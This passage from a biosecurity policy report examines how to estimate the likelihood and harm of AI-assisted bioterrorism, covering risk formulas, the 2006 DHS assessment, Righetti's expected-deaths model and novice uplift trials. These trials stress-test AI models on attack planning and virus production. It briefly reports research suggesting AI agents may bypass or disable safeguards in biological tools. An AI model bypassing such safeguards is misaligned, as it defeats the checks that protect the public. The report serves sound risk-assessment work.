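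The British procedure avoids the worst of this by using plausibility to compile the list and a separate likelihood score to order it. The scores are coarse. In Staffordshire's matrix, most boundaries between bands are about five times the previous one, and everything below 0.2% is in a single band, so a one-in-600 event gets the same score as a one-in-a-million event. An assessor of biological misuse would want a finer scale for rare and terrible events. Still, a band is a statement about probability, so later experience can count against it in a way that it can't count against a judgment of plausibility alone.

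Some scenarios can be ranked even without bands. By the conjunction rule, a scenario that requires everything another requires, plus one thing more, cannot be the more probable of the two. An attack that depends on a new pathogen *and* on a way of getting past a vaccine is at most as likely as one that depends on the new pathogen alone. The rule needs no data, but it works only when one scenario includes all the requirements of the other. An official can't use it to decide whether to worry more about a poisoning by a lone amateur or an epidemic started by a government laboratory. That comparison requires estimates of how often people of each kind would try and how often they would succeed.

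## Can the likelihood of deliberate misuse be estimated?

Estimating how often people will try to cause harm is much harder than estimating how often a machine will break. If a factory has a thousand pumps of the same make, an engineer who thinks each has a 0.1% chance of failing in a year expects one failure next year, while an engineer who thinks the chance is 1% expects ten. After a year, the number of failures will probably be enough to tell which engineer was right.

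If experts disagree about whether the yearly probability of a deliberately caused epidemic is 0.1% or 1%, they can't settle the matter by waiting. The chance of fifty years without such an epidemic is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, under the lower estimate and about 61% under the higher one. Fifty years without one would therefore favor the lower estimate by odds of only about 1.6 to 1.

### Hidden intent and opponents who adapt

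The record of past attempts is also incomplete, because police may keep a foiled plot quiet and a would-be attacker who gives up after a month leaves no record. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organization GovAI, cites the poison ricin as an example. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving ricin this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti that people form the intention to attack with it more than ten times a year, which is over thirty times the official figure.

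Intent also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, so a forecast based on the quiet years would have been far too low. If publicity encourages attempts, as Sandbrink suggests, such waves are more likely, though Righetti notes that the Covid-19 pandemic did not seem to increase ISIS's or al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons. Lone attackers may respond differently.

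Technical knowledge does little to fill these gaps. The head of the US National Counterproliferation Center testified in 2006, as quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that the key questions for intelligence agencies concerned what actual adversaries wanted and could do, and were "primarily not highly technical in nature". Agencies usually keep any answers they find secret, so an outside assessor of an AI tool lacks some of the best evidence.

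The third difficulty is that attackers respond to defenses. In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council compared terrorism with natural disasters in *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management and Reduction*. Strengthening a city's houses does not make an earthquake less likely there or more likely in the next city, but terrorists can look for an unprotected target. The committee thought, for example, that public preparations against smallpox had probably made it a poor choice for a rational terrorist. If so, stockpiling vaccine made a smallpox attack less likely even before any vaccine was used, but it may have made other kinds of attack more likely.

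### Threat × vulnerability × consequence

US agencies have often dealt with deliberate attacks by means of a formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

"Threat" here means the probability that someone attacks, rather than the person or group who might. Vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. Multiplying the three gives an expected loss. This is the same multiplication of probability by damage that Kaplan and Garrick distrusted, except that the probability is split into threat and vulnerability.

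The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox attacked the formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008). One of his objections is that the three terms are often correlated, and that a product of separate averages ignores this. An invented example shows how much it can matter. Two companies each host an AI tool, and each tool has a 10% chance a year of attracting one person who wants to kill 100 people with it. Tool A's safeguards are erratic. Half the time they let 10% of attempts through, and half the time 90%, for an average of 50%. Tool B's safeguards always let 60% through. The formula gives:

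- Tool A: 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 expected deaths a year
- Tool B: 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6 expected deaths a year

But if attackers can tell when tool A's safeguards are weak and wait for those periods, its true figure is 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9, and the ranking reverses. The formula still works if "vulnerability" means the chance of success at the times when attackers choose to act. The assessor then has to know how attackers choose those times, which is the hardest thing to find out.

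Cox also argued that the formula's scores are a poor guide to spending on defense. Suppose a group is certain to attack and will use whichever of two tools serves it better. It expects to kill 100 people with the first and 90 with the second. The formula assigns a risk of 100 to the first tool and zero to the second, because nobody intends to use the second. Withdrawing the first tool appears to save 100 lives, but it saves only 10, because the group switches to the second. For the same reason, the risks of separate tools can't simply be added, since each would be very dangerous if it were the only one available, but the group will attack only once.

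Another objection is that the numbers for threat, vulnerability and consequence are subjective and ambiguous. The problem is worst for threat, because it depends on what attackers know, and they may know about the assessment. If a government announces that an attack on a laboratory is unlikely and withdraws the guards, an attack may become likely as a result.

Cox's alternative is a two-level model, which he describes in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. The defenders predict the attacker's best response to each defense they could afford, then choose a defense based on those predictions. In the example above, a modest safeguard that cut the deaths from both tools by 30% would reduce the toll of the group's deadliest option to 70. That would save 30 lives, three times as many as withdrawing the first tool.

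Modeling how an attacker would best respond is a better way to choose between defenses, but it assumes that attackers choose well. Righetti cites research finding that many lone terrorists are incompetent and that terrorists in general are often poor strategists. A model that assumes a brilliant opponent will exaggerate what such people can do. More importantly for the question of likelihood, this kind of model does not estimate how many attackers there are.

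### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

The US government had by then tried to estimate the probabilities on a much larger scale. A 2004 presidential directive required regular assessments of biological threats, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed the first in January 2006, according to an interim report by the National Research Council. A Council committee reviewed the assessment at the department's request. Its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), severely criticized the assessment and identified mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results.

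The department had built an event tree, a diagram in which each step of an attack branches into possible outcomes. Its 17 stages ran from how often terrorists start an attack, through their choice of target and biological agent, to when someone detects the attack. Experts estimated the probability of every branch. The department multiplied the probabilities along each path to get the probability of that scenario, then multiplied the result by the number of deaths to get the scenario's contribution to the risk. A typical scenario might have a probability of about one in ten billion and cause tens of thousands of deaths. The department then ranked 28 agents by their total contributions.

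*Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* mainly criticizes the assessment for treating terrorists' decisions as random events. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than previously thought, the deaths in the model would change, but the probability that terrorists would choose that agent would not. The terrorists in the model also would not react to anything the United States did. Experts had to guess the choices in advance, and most of these experts came from a single contractor. They gave three of the 28 agents about 80% of the total probability of selection, but the executive summary did not include this information.

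Some of the mathematics was also wrong. After a successful attack, the terrorists in the model could try again, so the department needed the expected number of successful attacks before someone stopped them. If each further attack succeeds with probability λ, the answer is 1/(1 − λ). The department used 1 + λ/(1 + λ)². When the committee objected, the department sent a new formula, 1 + λ/(1 − λ)², which was also wrong. For λ = 0.9, the correct answer is 10, while the department's formulas give about 1.25 and 91. Since the model multiplied the death toll by this number, its estimate could have been too low by a factor of about eight or too high by a factor of about nine. Even the correct formula assumes that a country learns nothing from being attacked, which the committee also doubted.

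The department then divided each agent's risk by the total, so that the risks added up to 1, and did not publish the total. The committee pointed out that if better detection and quarantine cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of the published numbers would change. The assessment therefore could not show whether the country had become safer. Walsh conceded that his relative ratings might have the same weakness.

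Finally, the model drew random samples from the range of values that experts had given for each probability. The committee proved that only the mean of each range affects the overall distribution of deaths, so the sampling complicated the model needlessly. This seems to contradict Kaplan and Garrick, who wanted a family of risk curves to show how much the analysts didn't know. The proof is correct, but a single curve based on the means does not show that uncertainty. The committee accepted this loss because it thought nobody using the assessment would make meaningful use of the family of curves. That may have been true of this assessment, but it is a strange reason to discard information about uncertainty when the main problem in this subject is how little is known.

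The committee wanted the analysis to produce the probabilities of terrorists' decisions instead of taking them as inputs. Analysts would model terrorists as opponents who watch American defenses and pursue their own aims. The committee also wanted the Department of Homeland Security to drop the stages for how often terrorists start attacks and whether they repeat them, merge some other stages, and report absolute risk. It asked the department to define its technical terms because it had heard officials use some of them inconsistently and incorrectly. The department replied that it would adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", which let it judge which recommendations qualified.

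The committee's approach would evaluate hypothetical attacks by capable opponents, and so produce a conservative estimate. The committee did not claim that it would predict what terrorists will do. A conservative estimate is sensible for an agency dividing an existing biodefense budget. A company deciding whether to release an AI model has a different problem, because caution is worthwhile only if enough people are likely to attempt misuse.

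### From capability to expected deaths

Righetti accepts that problem and gives a numerical estimate of intent. He estimates the danger of lone attackers using a contagious virus to cause an epidemic. He defines lone attackers as one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization, and an epidemic as an outbreak that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. The estimate excludes states, larger groups and poisons, so he regards it as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

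His model multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths a year = actors × laboratory success × operational success × radicalization × escalation × damages

He estimates the first four separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else with enough money. In the table, three values separated by semicolons refer to these groups in that order.

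| Parameter | What it measures | Baseline | With more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | People with the education and money to try | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Unchanged |
| Laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% |
| Operational success | Share of those who could also manage it in the real world | 67%; 33%; 33% | Unchanged |
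| Radicalization | People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 |
| Escalation | Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | Unchanged |
| Damages | Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Unchanged |

In his summary, Righetti labels the operational figures as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but in his detailed tables he treats them as success rates, as the table above does.

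"More capable AI" means AI systems that have crossed two hypothetical thresholds. In a controlled trial, they would have to raise by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can complete a difficult virology task. They would also have to help people write attack plans that a panel of security specialists judges satisfactory. Righetti's results are conditional on AI crossing both thresholds, and he assumes that nobody has added safeguards in response.

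The evidence is much better for some parameters than for others. He estimates the number of actors from statistics on degrees and wealth, and damages from a large literature on natural pandemics. The chance of laboratory success is much more contentious. Some of the specialists he interviewed thought that even a PhD biologist would struggle outside their own field, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources. He estimates that only about 8% of those willing to spend one month on an attempt would persist for a year, so an AI tool would have to help people quickly to make much difference.

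There is no direct evidence about operational success, so he compared terrorists with other people who attempt difficult crimes. Only two of 32 recorded plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured the target, which suggests a floor of about 6% for the chance of success. Of 23 sophisticated heists, 18 succeeded, which suggests a ceiling of 78%. These comparisons are somewhat far-fetched and leave a wide range, but they rule out the extremes.

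Like Walsh, Righetti uses conditional probabilities to allow for correlation between these steps. He estimates operational success only among those who have passed the laboratory stage, and raises those rates by judgment instead of adding a formal correlation.

### The results and the reviewers

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) reviewed the report and made their own estimates. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in parentheses.

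| | Yearly probability of an epidemic, baseline | The same, with more capable AI | Expected deaths a year, baseline | The same, with more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15%–13%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers | 0.1% (0.01%–1%) | 0.6% (0.1%–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

Righetti's medians come from simulations, so multiplying the rounded inputs in the earlier table does not reproduce them exactly, but it does show roughly where the increase comes from. At the baseline, PhD biologists account for about 70% of the probability. With more capable AI, science graduates account for more than 60%, because there are so many more of them. If an AI system also helped people to discover new dangerous viruses, the median would rise to 50,000 expected deaths a year.

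He values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year and concludes that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But OpenAI's threshold is for the size of a harm if it happens, whereas he has already multiplied his figure by a small probability.

The medians may also understate the expected death toll, because the simulated answers above the median extend much further from it than those below, into the hundreds of thousands. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a scale of powers of ten, the mean is about four times the median, which would put the mean with more capable AI above 50,000. The National Research Council's proof implies that the mean is the right figure for a single expected death toll.

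The close agreement between Righetti and his reviewers is weaker evidence than it looks. They were reviewing his report and filling in the parameters of his model, so his numbers may have influenced theirs. Eleven people is also a small group.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute conducted a larger survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. This increase is fivefold, compared with about sevenfold for Righetti and sixfold for his reviewers, but the events differ. The institute counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, ten times Righetti's minimum, which should lower the probability, but it did not limit the cause to lone attackers, which should raise it. Judging which difference matters more would require another estimate, so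 the similar figures do not confirm each other.

The two studies are also not independent, because Righetti used answers from the institute's survey to set some of his parameters. Their estimates of laboratory success are fairly close. The survey implies about 11% for PhD biologists and 1% for science graduates, while he used 20% and 1%. They differ far more on willingness to attack. Forecasts for PhD biologists ran from 1 to 100 per million, and he chose 0.3 per million. He thought that some respondents had misunderstood the question, and gave more weight to comparisons with other rare crimes. That may be right, since 100 per million would mean fifteen of the world's 150,000 such people trying every year. But willingness to attack, where he departed furthest from the survey, is also the parameter with the least evidence.

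### Are such wide intervals any use?

The top of the interval from 0.15% to 13% is more than 80 times the bottom, so a sceptic could reasonably say that the likelihood is still unknown. The baseline interval reaches 1.4%, which is higher than the median with more capable AI, so the estimates may seem compatible with AI making no difference.

That last inference is mistaken, because most of the uncertainty affects both estimates equally. If ten times as many people want to start epidemics as Righetti supposes, both probabilities rise about tenfold and the ratio between them stays the same. The chance of escalation and the number of deaths cancel out of the ratio. His model is therefore a better guide to how much AI would multiply the danger than to how great the danger is.

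Some decisions don't need a precise estimate. More capable AI adds roughly 1,000 expected deaths a year at the low ends of the intervals and about 270,000 at the high ends. At Righetti's valuation, those losses are equivalent to about $9 billion and more than $2 trillion a year. Subtracting the ends of the intervals in this way is crude, but a safeguard that prevented the whole increase for $1 billion a year would be worth buying in either case. The same safeguard at $100 billion a year would be worth buying only at the high ends, so the intervals are too wide to settle that decision.

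The better defense of the numbers is that people can use them to find where they disagree, which they can't do with words such as "unlikely" and "serious". For PhD biologists, the top of Righetti's interval for operational success is 2.5 times the bottom, compared with ten times for laboratory success and a hundred times for radicalization. Two people who argue about whether AI makes bioterrorism likely may discover that they agree about the AI and disagree about how many biologists are radicalized. Trials of uplift could narrow the range for laboratory success, but even a perfect trial would leave the hundredfold range for radicalization. Governments with secret intelligence might be able to narrow that range.

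However, a model can show only disagreements about the parameters it includes. Righetti's attackers can't switch to another weapon if their route is blocked, and he supplies their willingness to attack as an input, as the experts did for Homeland Security. He recognizes that people are more likely to attempt what they think they can achieve, and suggests that a later model could link willingness to perceived ability. For now, he doubles the radicalization rate by hand for everyone without a PhD. On his rounded inputs, leaving that rate unchanged would reduce the probability of an epidemic with more capable AI by about two-fifths.

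## What does a test of an AI tool's capability show about risk?

Of the six numbers in Righetti's model, experimenters can most directly measure the share of people who could succeed in a laboratory. But most tests of AI measure something further from harm, such as how many exam questions a model answers correctly. To get from a test score to a risk, an assessor has to make four inferences, and each needs its own evidence.

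| Inference | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model answers well, so it helps people | A comparison of people who work with the model and similar people who work without it |
| It helps people at a computer, so it helps them in a laboratory | The same comparison, with physical work |
| People could succeed in a laboratory, so someone will try | Information about who wants to do harm and whether they would use the tool |
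| Someone tries, so the attempt causes harm | Information about the remaining steps, such as avoiding detection, and about the medical response |

Strong evidence for one inference doesn't help with the next.

### From a model's score to a user's performance

The simplest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports results from the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems that arise in laboratories. The best model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. This score shows that the model can produce good answers, but a novice still has to ask the right questions and tell the good answers from the bad ones.

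Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices can do this. ("LLM" stands for large language model, and "in silico" means on a computer.) They gave tasks from eight benchmarks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and problem-solving tasks either with AI or without it. People working without AI could search the internet, while those working with it could use several of the leading models of mid-2025.

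AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure (5 to 95 for a 5% chance). The novices with AI were right about three and a half times as often, which is still a large uplift. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The study's main weakness is that only ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks.

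The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology benchmark, the models scored 49.2% alone, while novices using them scored 25.3%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. An assessor therefore can't tell from a model's score alone how well its users will do, or even whether they will do better or worse than the model.

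Planning an attack involves more than answering questions, and for several years researchers have tested how AI affects people's plans. In a study published in 2024, RAND, an American research institute, had 45 people in 15 teams plan biological attacks. It randomly assigned each team to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The plans made with AI were not significantly more viable (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 64% of the time). RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, but in later studies researchers have also compared AI with the internet alone.

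*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study of a model that had not yet been released. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The researchers, several of whom worked at Amazon, recruited 527 participants, 139 of them for biology. All had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. Each biology participant planned an attack for an imaginary attacker with $7,500. Some used the internet, some used the model, and some planned with the internet and then revised their plans with the model. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

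The model gave no "material" uplift in biology, although the experts rated 19% of the biological plans made with it as expert-level. These findings are compatible because the 19% has no comparison group, so it measures the quality of the assisted work but not how much the model contributed to it. Many company safety tests have the same gap when they report only that a model's answers reached expert quality.

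A finding of "no material uplift" can also coexist with a large proportional increase in risk when the starting probability is tiny. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. This is a reasonable way to screen out noise. However, one of their scales was the chance that a plan would cause mass casualties, and the lowest of the experts' average estimates for biological plans made with the model was 2.6%. Even if the figure without the model had been a tenth of that, the tenfold increase would have been only 2.3 percentage points, too small to count as material.

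### From a plan to the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in which participants, unlike those in the studies above, had to make something. From June to August 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to only the internet. All the participants worked alone, without written instructions, on five tasks that modeled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

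The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five without it (6.6%). If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

Other results were more favorable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, especially growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059, just short of the usual standard for significance). A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, or from a reduction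 of about a quarter to more than a doubling. This analysis deserves less trust than one planned beforehand, because the researchers chose it after seeing the main results.

The trial was too small for such a difficult workflow. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the completion rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

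The trial's estimate for its main outcome is imprecise. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, AI would raise completion from 6.6% to about 17%. That would meet Righetti's hypothetical threshold of a 10-point increase, though he had people with science degrees in mind. Righetti was also a senior author of the trial.

The trial was unrealistic in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find, and simplified some of the work. They also used models without safety classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests, so the trial was closer to a test of the models' inherent capability than of the capability that remains after safeguards. But participants could not study outside the sessions or ask other people for help.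 Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

### Why the two trials do not contradict each other

The headline results of the trials by Zhang and Hong appear to conflict, since one found a fourfold benefit and the other found none.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Work | Answering questions and writing code | Five laboratory tasks |
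| Time | Up to 13 hours for a task | Eight weeks |
| Success without AI | About 5% | 6.6% for the core tasks |
| Success with AI | Over 17% | 5.2% for the core tasks |
| Main ratio | 4.16, an odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) | 0.79, a ratio of probabilities (0.24 to 2.62) |

The models were largely the same, so the difference is more likely to come from the tasks. A benchmark question requires only a correct answer, but in the laboratory the participant still has to find the right materials, carry out the steps, notice when something has gone wrong and start again. A tool could therefore triple people's success at answering questions and barely change how often they finish the experiment.

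The statistics also exaggerate the gap. An odds ratio is further from 1 than the ratio of probabilities, and the difference grows as success becomes more common. For growing cells, the ratio of probabilities in Hong's trial was 1.25 and the odds ratio was about 1.8. More than half of the people without AI succeeded, so the ratio of probabilities could not have been higher than about 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. Ratios from an easy task and a hard task are therefore not comparable, even within one trial.

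Converting the interval from Zhang's study to a ratio of probabilities, starting from a success rate of 5%, gives a range of about 2.4 to 5.3, which overlaps slightly with both of Hong's intervals. The studies wouldn't conflict even without this overlap, because they measured success at different things.

### Is hands-on skill the main barrier?

The gap between the two trials may suggest, but doesn't prove, that attackers mainly lack *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people gain through practice and can't easily get from a text. Researchers disagree about how much protection the need for such knowledge offers.

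In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that the evidence for AI-related biological risk is immature. They reviewed four studies of language models and attack planning, most of which involved the same contractor. Three compared the models with the internet and found no clearly significant uplift, and the fourth made no such comparison. None examined whether an attacker with better information could carry out the physical work. They also argue that specialized biological tools are unreliable outside the tasks they were built for and need skilled users, which limits the danger mainly to states and other sophisticated actors. They conclude that current AI poses no immediate risk, but they call it irresponsible to dismiss future risk and ask researchers to study the whole chain from intention to harm.

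Their request for whole-chain studies is sound, but their conclusion about current AI goes further than their evidence. If the studies are too weak to show that AI helps attackers, they can't rule it out either. A "non-significant increase" in a study of 45 people is compatible with anything from no effect to quite a large one.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), by contrast, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also asked three models from 2024 about producing a live virus, judged the instructions accurate, and concluded that such models can already guide a motivated user. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, biologists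 at the nonprofit SecureBio, also warn against relying on attackers' inexperience, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

Brent and McKelvey's evidence supports the word "capability" in their title better than "risk". They tested what the models wrote, but no novice tried to follow it. The bomb maker shows that one determined person acquired difficult skills without a teacher, but his case comes from a different field and doesn't show how many others failed. Brent and McKelvey's paper came out seven weeks before the laboratory trial's results and used older models, although Chan and colleagues describe it as a later response to the trial.

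The laboratory trial supports part of each case. More than half of the novices who had only the internet grew cells, a task that experts expected to be hard because it depends on practice. This suggests Brent and McKelvey are right that people overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier, at least for some tasks. But Hong and colleagues also found that models often gave novices the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. That counts against the claim that models released a year earlier could already guide such people accurately, unless experts know better what to ask. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests watching someone do the work still matters.

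The results are equally mixed for Peppin and colleagues. They had warned about this difference between answering questions and completing laboratory work, and had asked for studies like the laboratory trial. But they also found no good evidence that AI gives people better access to information than the internet does, and Zhang's results are now strong evidence that it does.

### Why a null result with old models does not limit new ones

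The reasons the novices failed are more useful than the completion rate for predicting what newer models will do. A more accurate model could make a large difference if they failed because a model recommended the wrong materials, but improved written advice might not help much if they failed because they handled cells clumsily.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, including correct recommendations where a mid-2025 model had made wrong ones. Better advice reduces one cause of failure but not the others. It doesn't show that novices with a 2026 model would finish more often, and no public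 laboratory trial appears to have tested that yet.

The trial's upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies to the models and users of mid-2025. It reflects uncertainty about what would happen if researchers repeated the same trial, not the effect of a better model, a simpler interface or users with more practice at getting help from AI. Similarly, RAND's null result with 2023 models did not predict how well novices would answer biology questions with 2025 models.

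Newer models also won't necessarily give a large uplift in the laboratory. The novices who used AI most did not do better at growing cells, and if manual work holds people back, models could improve for years with little effect on how many novices complete the work. Gupta's study, published in July 2026, still found no material uplift for biological plans. A null result with an old model is a reason to repeat the trial with a newer one, but it doesn't predict what the new trial will find.

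### Uplift for whom, and compared with what?

The same model can give different people very different amounts of uplift. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. Experts in a neighboring field might use AI to fill particular gaps, and experts in the relevant field may mostly save time. This is plausible, but the laboratory trial can't settle it, because Hong and colleagues deliberately recruited people with very little experience. Within that group, they found no clear sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells.

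Which group gets more uplift depends on whether an assessor measures it as a ratio or in percentage points. In the figures Righetti chose, more capable AI multiplies the rate of laboratory success by ten for people without a scientific education and by two for PhD biologists. But the rate rises by 0.9 percentage points for the first group and by 20 for the second. A single uplift figure for all users would not show these differences between groups.

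The comparison condition matters just as much, because the same AI can look less useful when the control group has a better resource. In one virology task in Zhang and colleagues' study, the researchers gave everyone the main scientific paper they needed, and the advantage of AI disappeared. Scores were 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. This is weak evidence, because some models refused to help and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

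Comparing an AI tool with "the internet without AI" is also becoming artificial, because search engines now show AI summaries. Hong and colleagues had to block these summaries, and Zhang's control group had to avoid them. This kind of comparison measures what AI in general has added, which will usually be more than one new model adds to the tools people ordinarily use today.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the second kind. Reflection publishes models that anyone can download, and it rated its model Beam as "Limited" for biological weapons, meaning no material change relative to comparable open models. Its human trial had 20 participants, compared Beam with another open model rather than with the internet, and involved no laboratory work. The comparison is fair for judging whether this particular release makes matters worse. But if every developer compares its model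 with the previous one, a large cumulative change can go unnoticed. Suppose each new model makes users 10% more likely to succeed than the last, and trials can detect only increases of 20% or more. Every model would pass, yet after eight of them users would be more than twice as likely to succeed as before the first (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1).

### When an AI agent operates the tool

The user of a biological tool may also be an *AI agent*, a general-purpose model that can plan a series of steps and carry them out with other software, including specialized biological tools. Agents matter because many of these tools are hard to use. The user has to choose the right one, prepare the data in the right format, often type commands without a graphical interface, and interpret technical output.

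*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes how AI agents could affect the risk from biological tools. If an agent does the work that requires training, untrained people could use tools that were previously beyond them. Agents might also help sophisticated users combine several tools, which could increase the maximum possible harm. In either case, the combination may have capabilities that neither the agent nor the tools show when tested alone.

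| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Without the biological tool | 1% | 2% |
| With the biological tool | 1% | 12% |

An assessor who tests the tool alone finds that it adds nothing, since the novice can't operate it. One who tests the agent alone finds that it adds 1 percentage point. Used together, the tool and the agent add 11 points, 10 more than the sum of the separate results, even though the tool itself hasn't changed. Similarly, the protein-design model from the start of this report would still produce three working designs in ten if an agent ran it, but many more people could get those designs. Because an agent can now supply the skill, Peppin's argument that biological tools endanger the world mainly when skilled people use them is weaker than it was.

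It is less clear how far this has already happened. The brief draws on discussions with experts and mostly describes what agents "may" do. It cites RAND research from June 2026 indicating that agents can already make initial choices among biological tools and operate them, and other work suggesting that agents may bypass or disable safeguards built into the tools. Agents could also take over some of the manual work. Chan and colleagues describe a system that combined AI agents with a two-armed robot and grew cells about as well as people do by hand. A novice with such equipment would need less practice, but few novices have it.

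These results show what AI tools can do. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself. For now, the likelihood of deliberate misuse depends on people who want to cause harm.

### From ability to harm

Volunteers in a trial have no wish to hurt anyone, so the trial can't show who would attempt an attack. Evidence of that has to come from what dangerous people do with the tools. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports University of Cambridge research that found members of Boko Haram, a militant group, had used several general-purpose models, including to design explosive devices. This shows that a violent group will take up AI when it is useful, but not that the group has any interest in biology.

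AI companies can see some attempts at misuse directly. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked several people who might have been trying to use pathogens as weapons, according to a Greek summary on enikos.gr of a *New York Times* analysis. Some of the requests seem to have come from state laboratories. In the same article, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, says that chatbots have so far had a fairly limited net effect on biosecurity risk. Records of blocked requests are valuable because they concern actual users, but asking a suspicious question falls far short of attempting an attack, and the developer of a downloadable model may never see the questions.

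Even an assessor with good information about attempts couldn't assume that harm would rise by the same percentage as success in a trial. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people who attempt an attack succeed in the laboratory without AI, and that half of those complete the remaining steps, so 5 cause harm. With AI, 14 succeed in the laboratory, an increase of 40%. If the four extra people are less capable than the others and only one of them completes the remaining steps, 6 people cause harm instead of 5, an increase of 20%. If AI also helps with the later steps, the increase in harm could exceed 40%.

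No experiment can ethically test those later steps from beginning to end. Gupta and colleagues asked experts in terrorism and law enforcement to estimate how likely each plan was to escape detection and succeed, and acknowledged that these judgments were projections. In biology, the experts judged that the model did not materially improve these parts of the plans either. Their ratings are useful evidence about the written plans, but whether a real attacker could carry them out still depends on expert judgment.

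## What do existing indexes and scoring systems measure?

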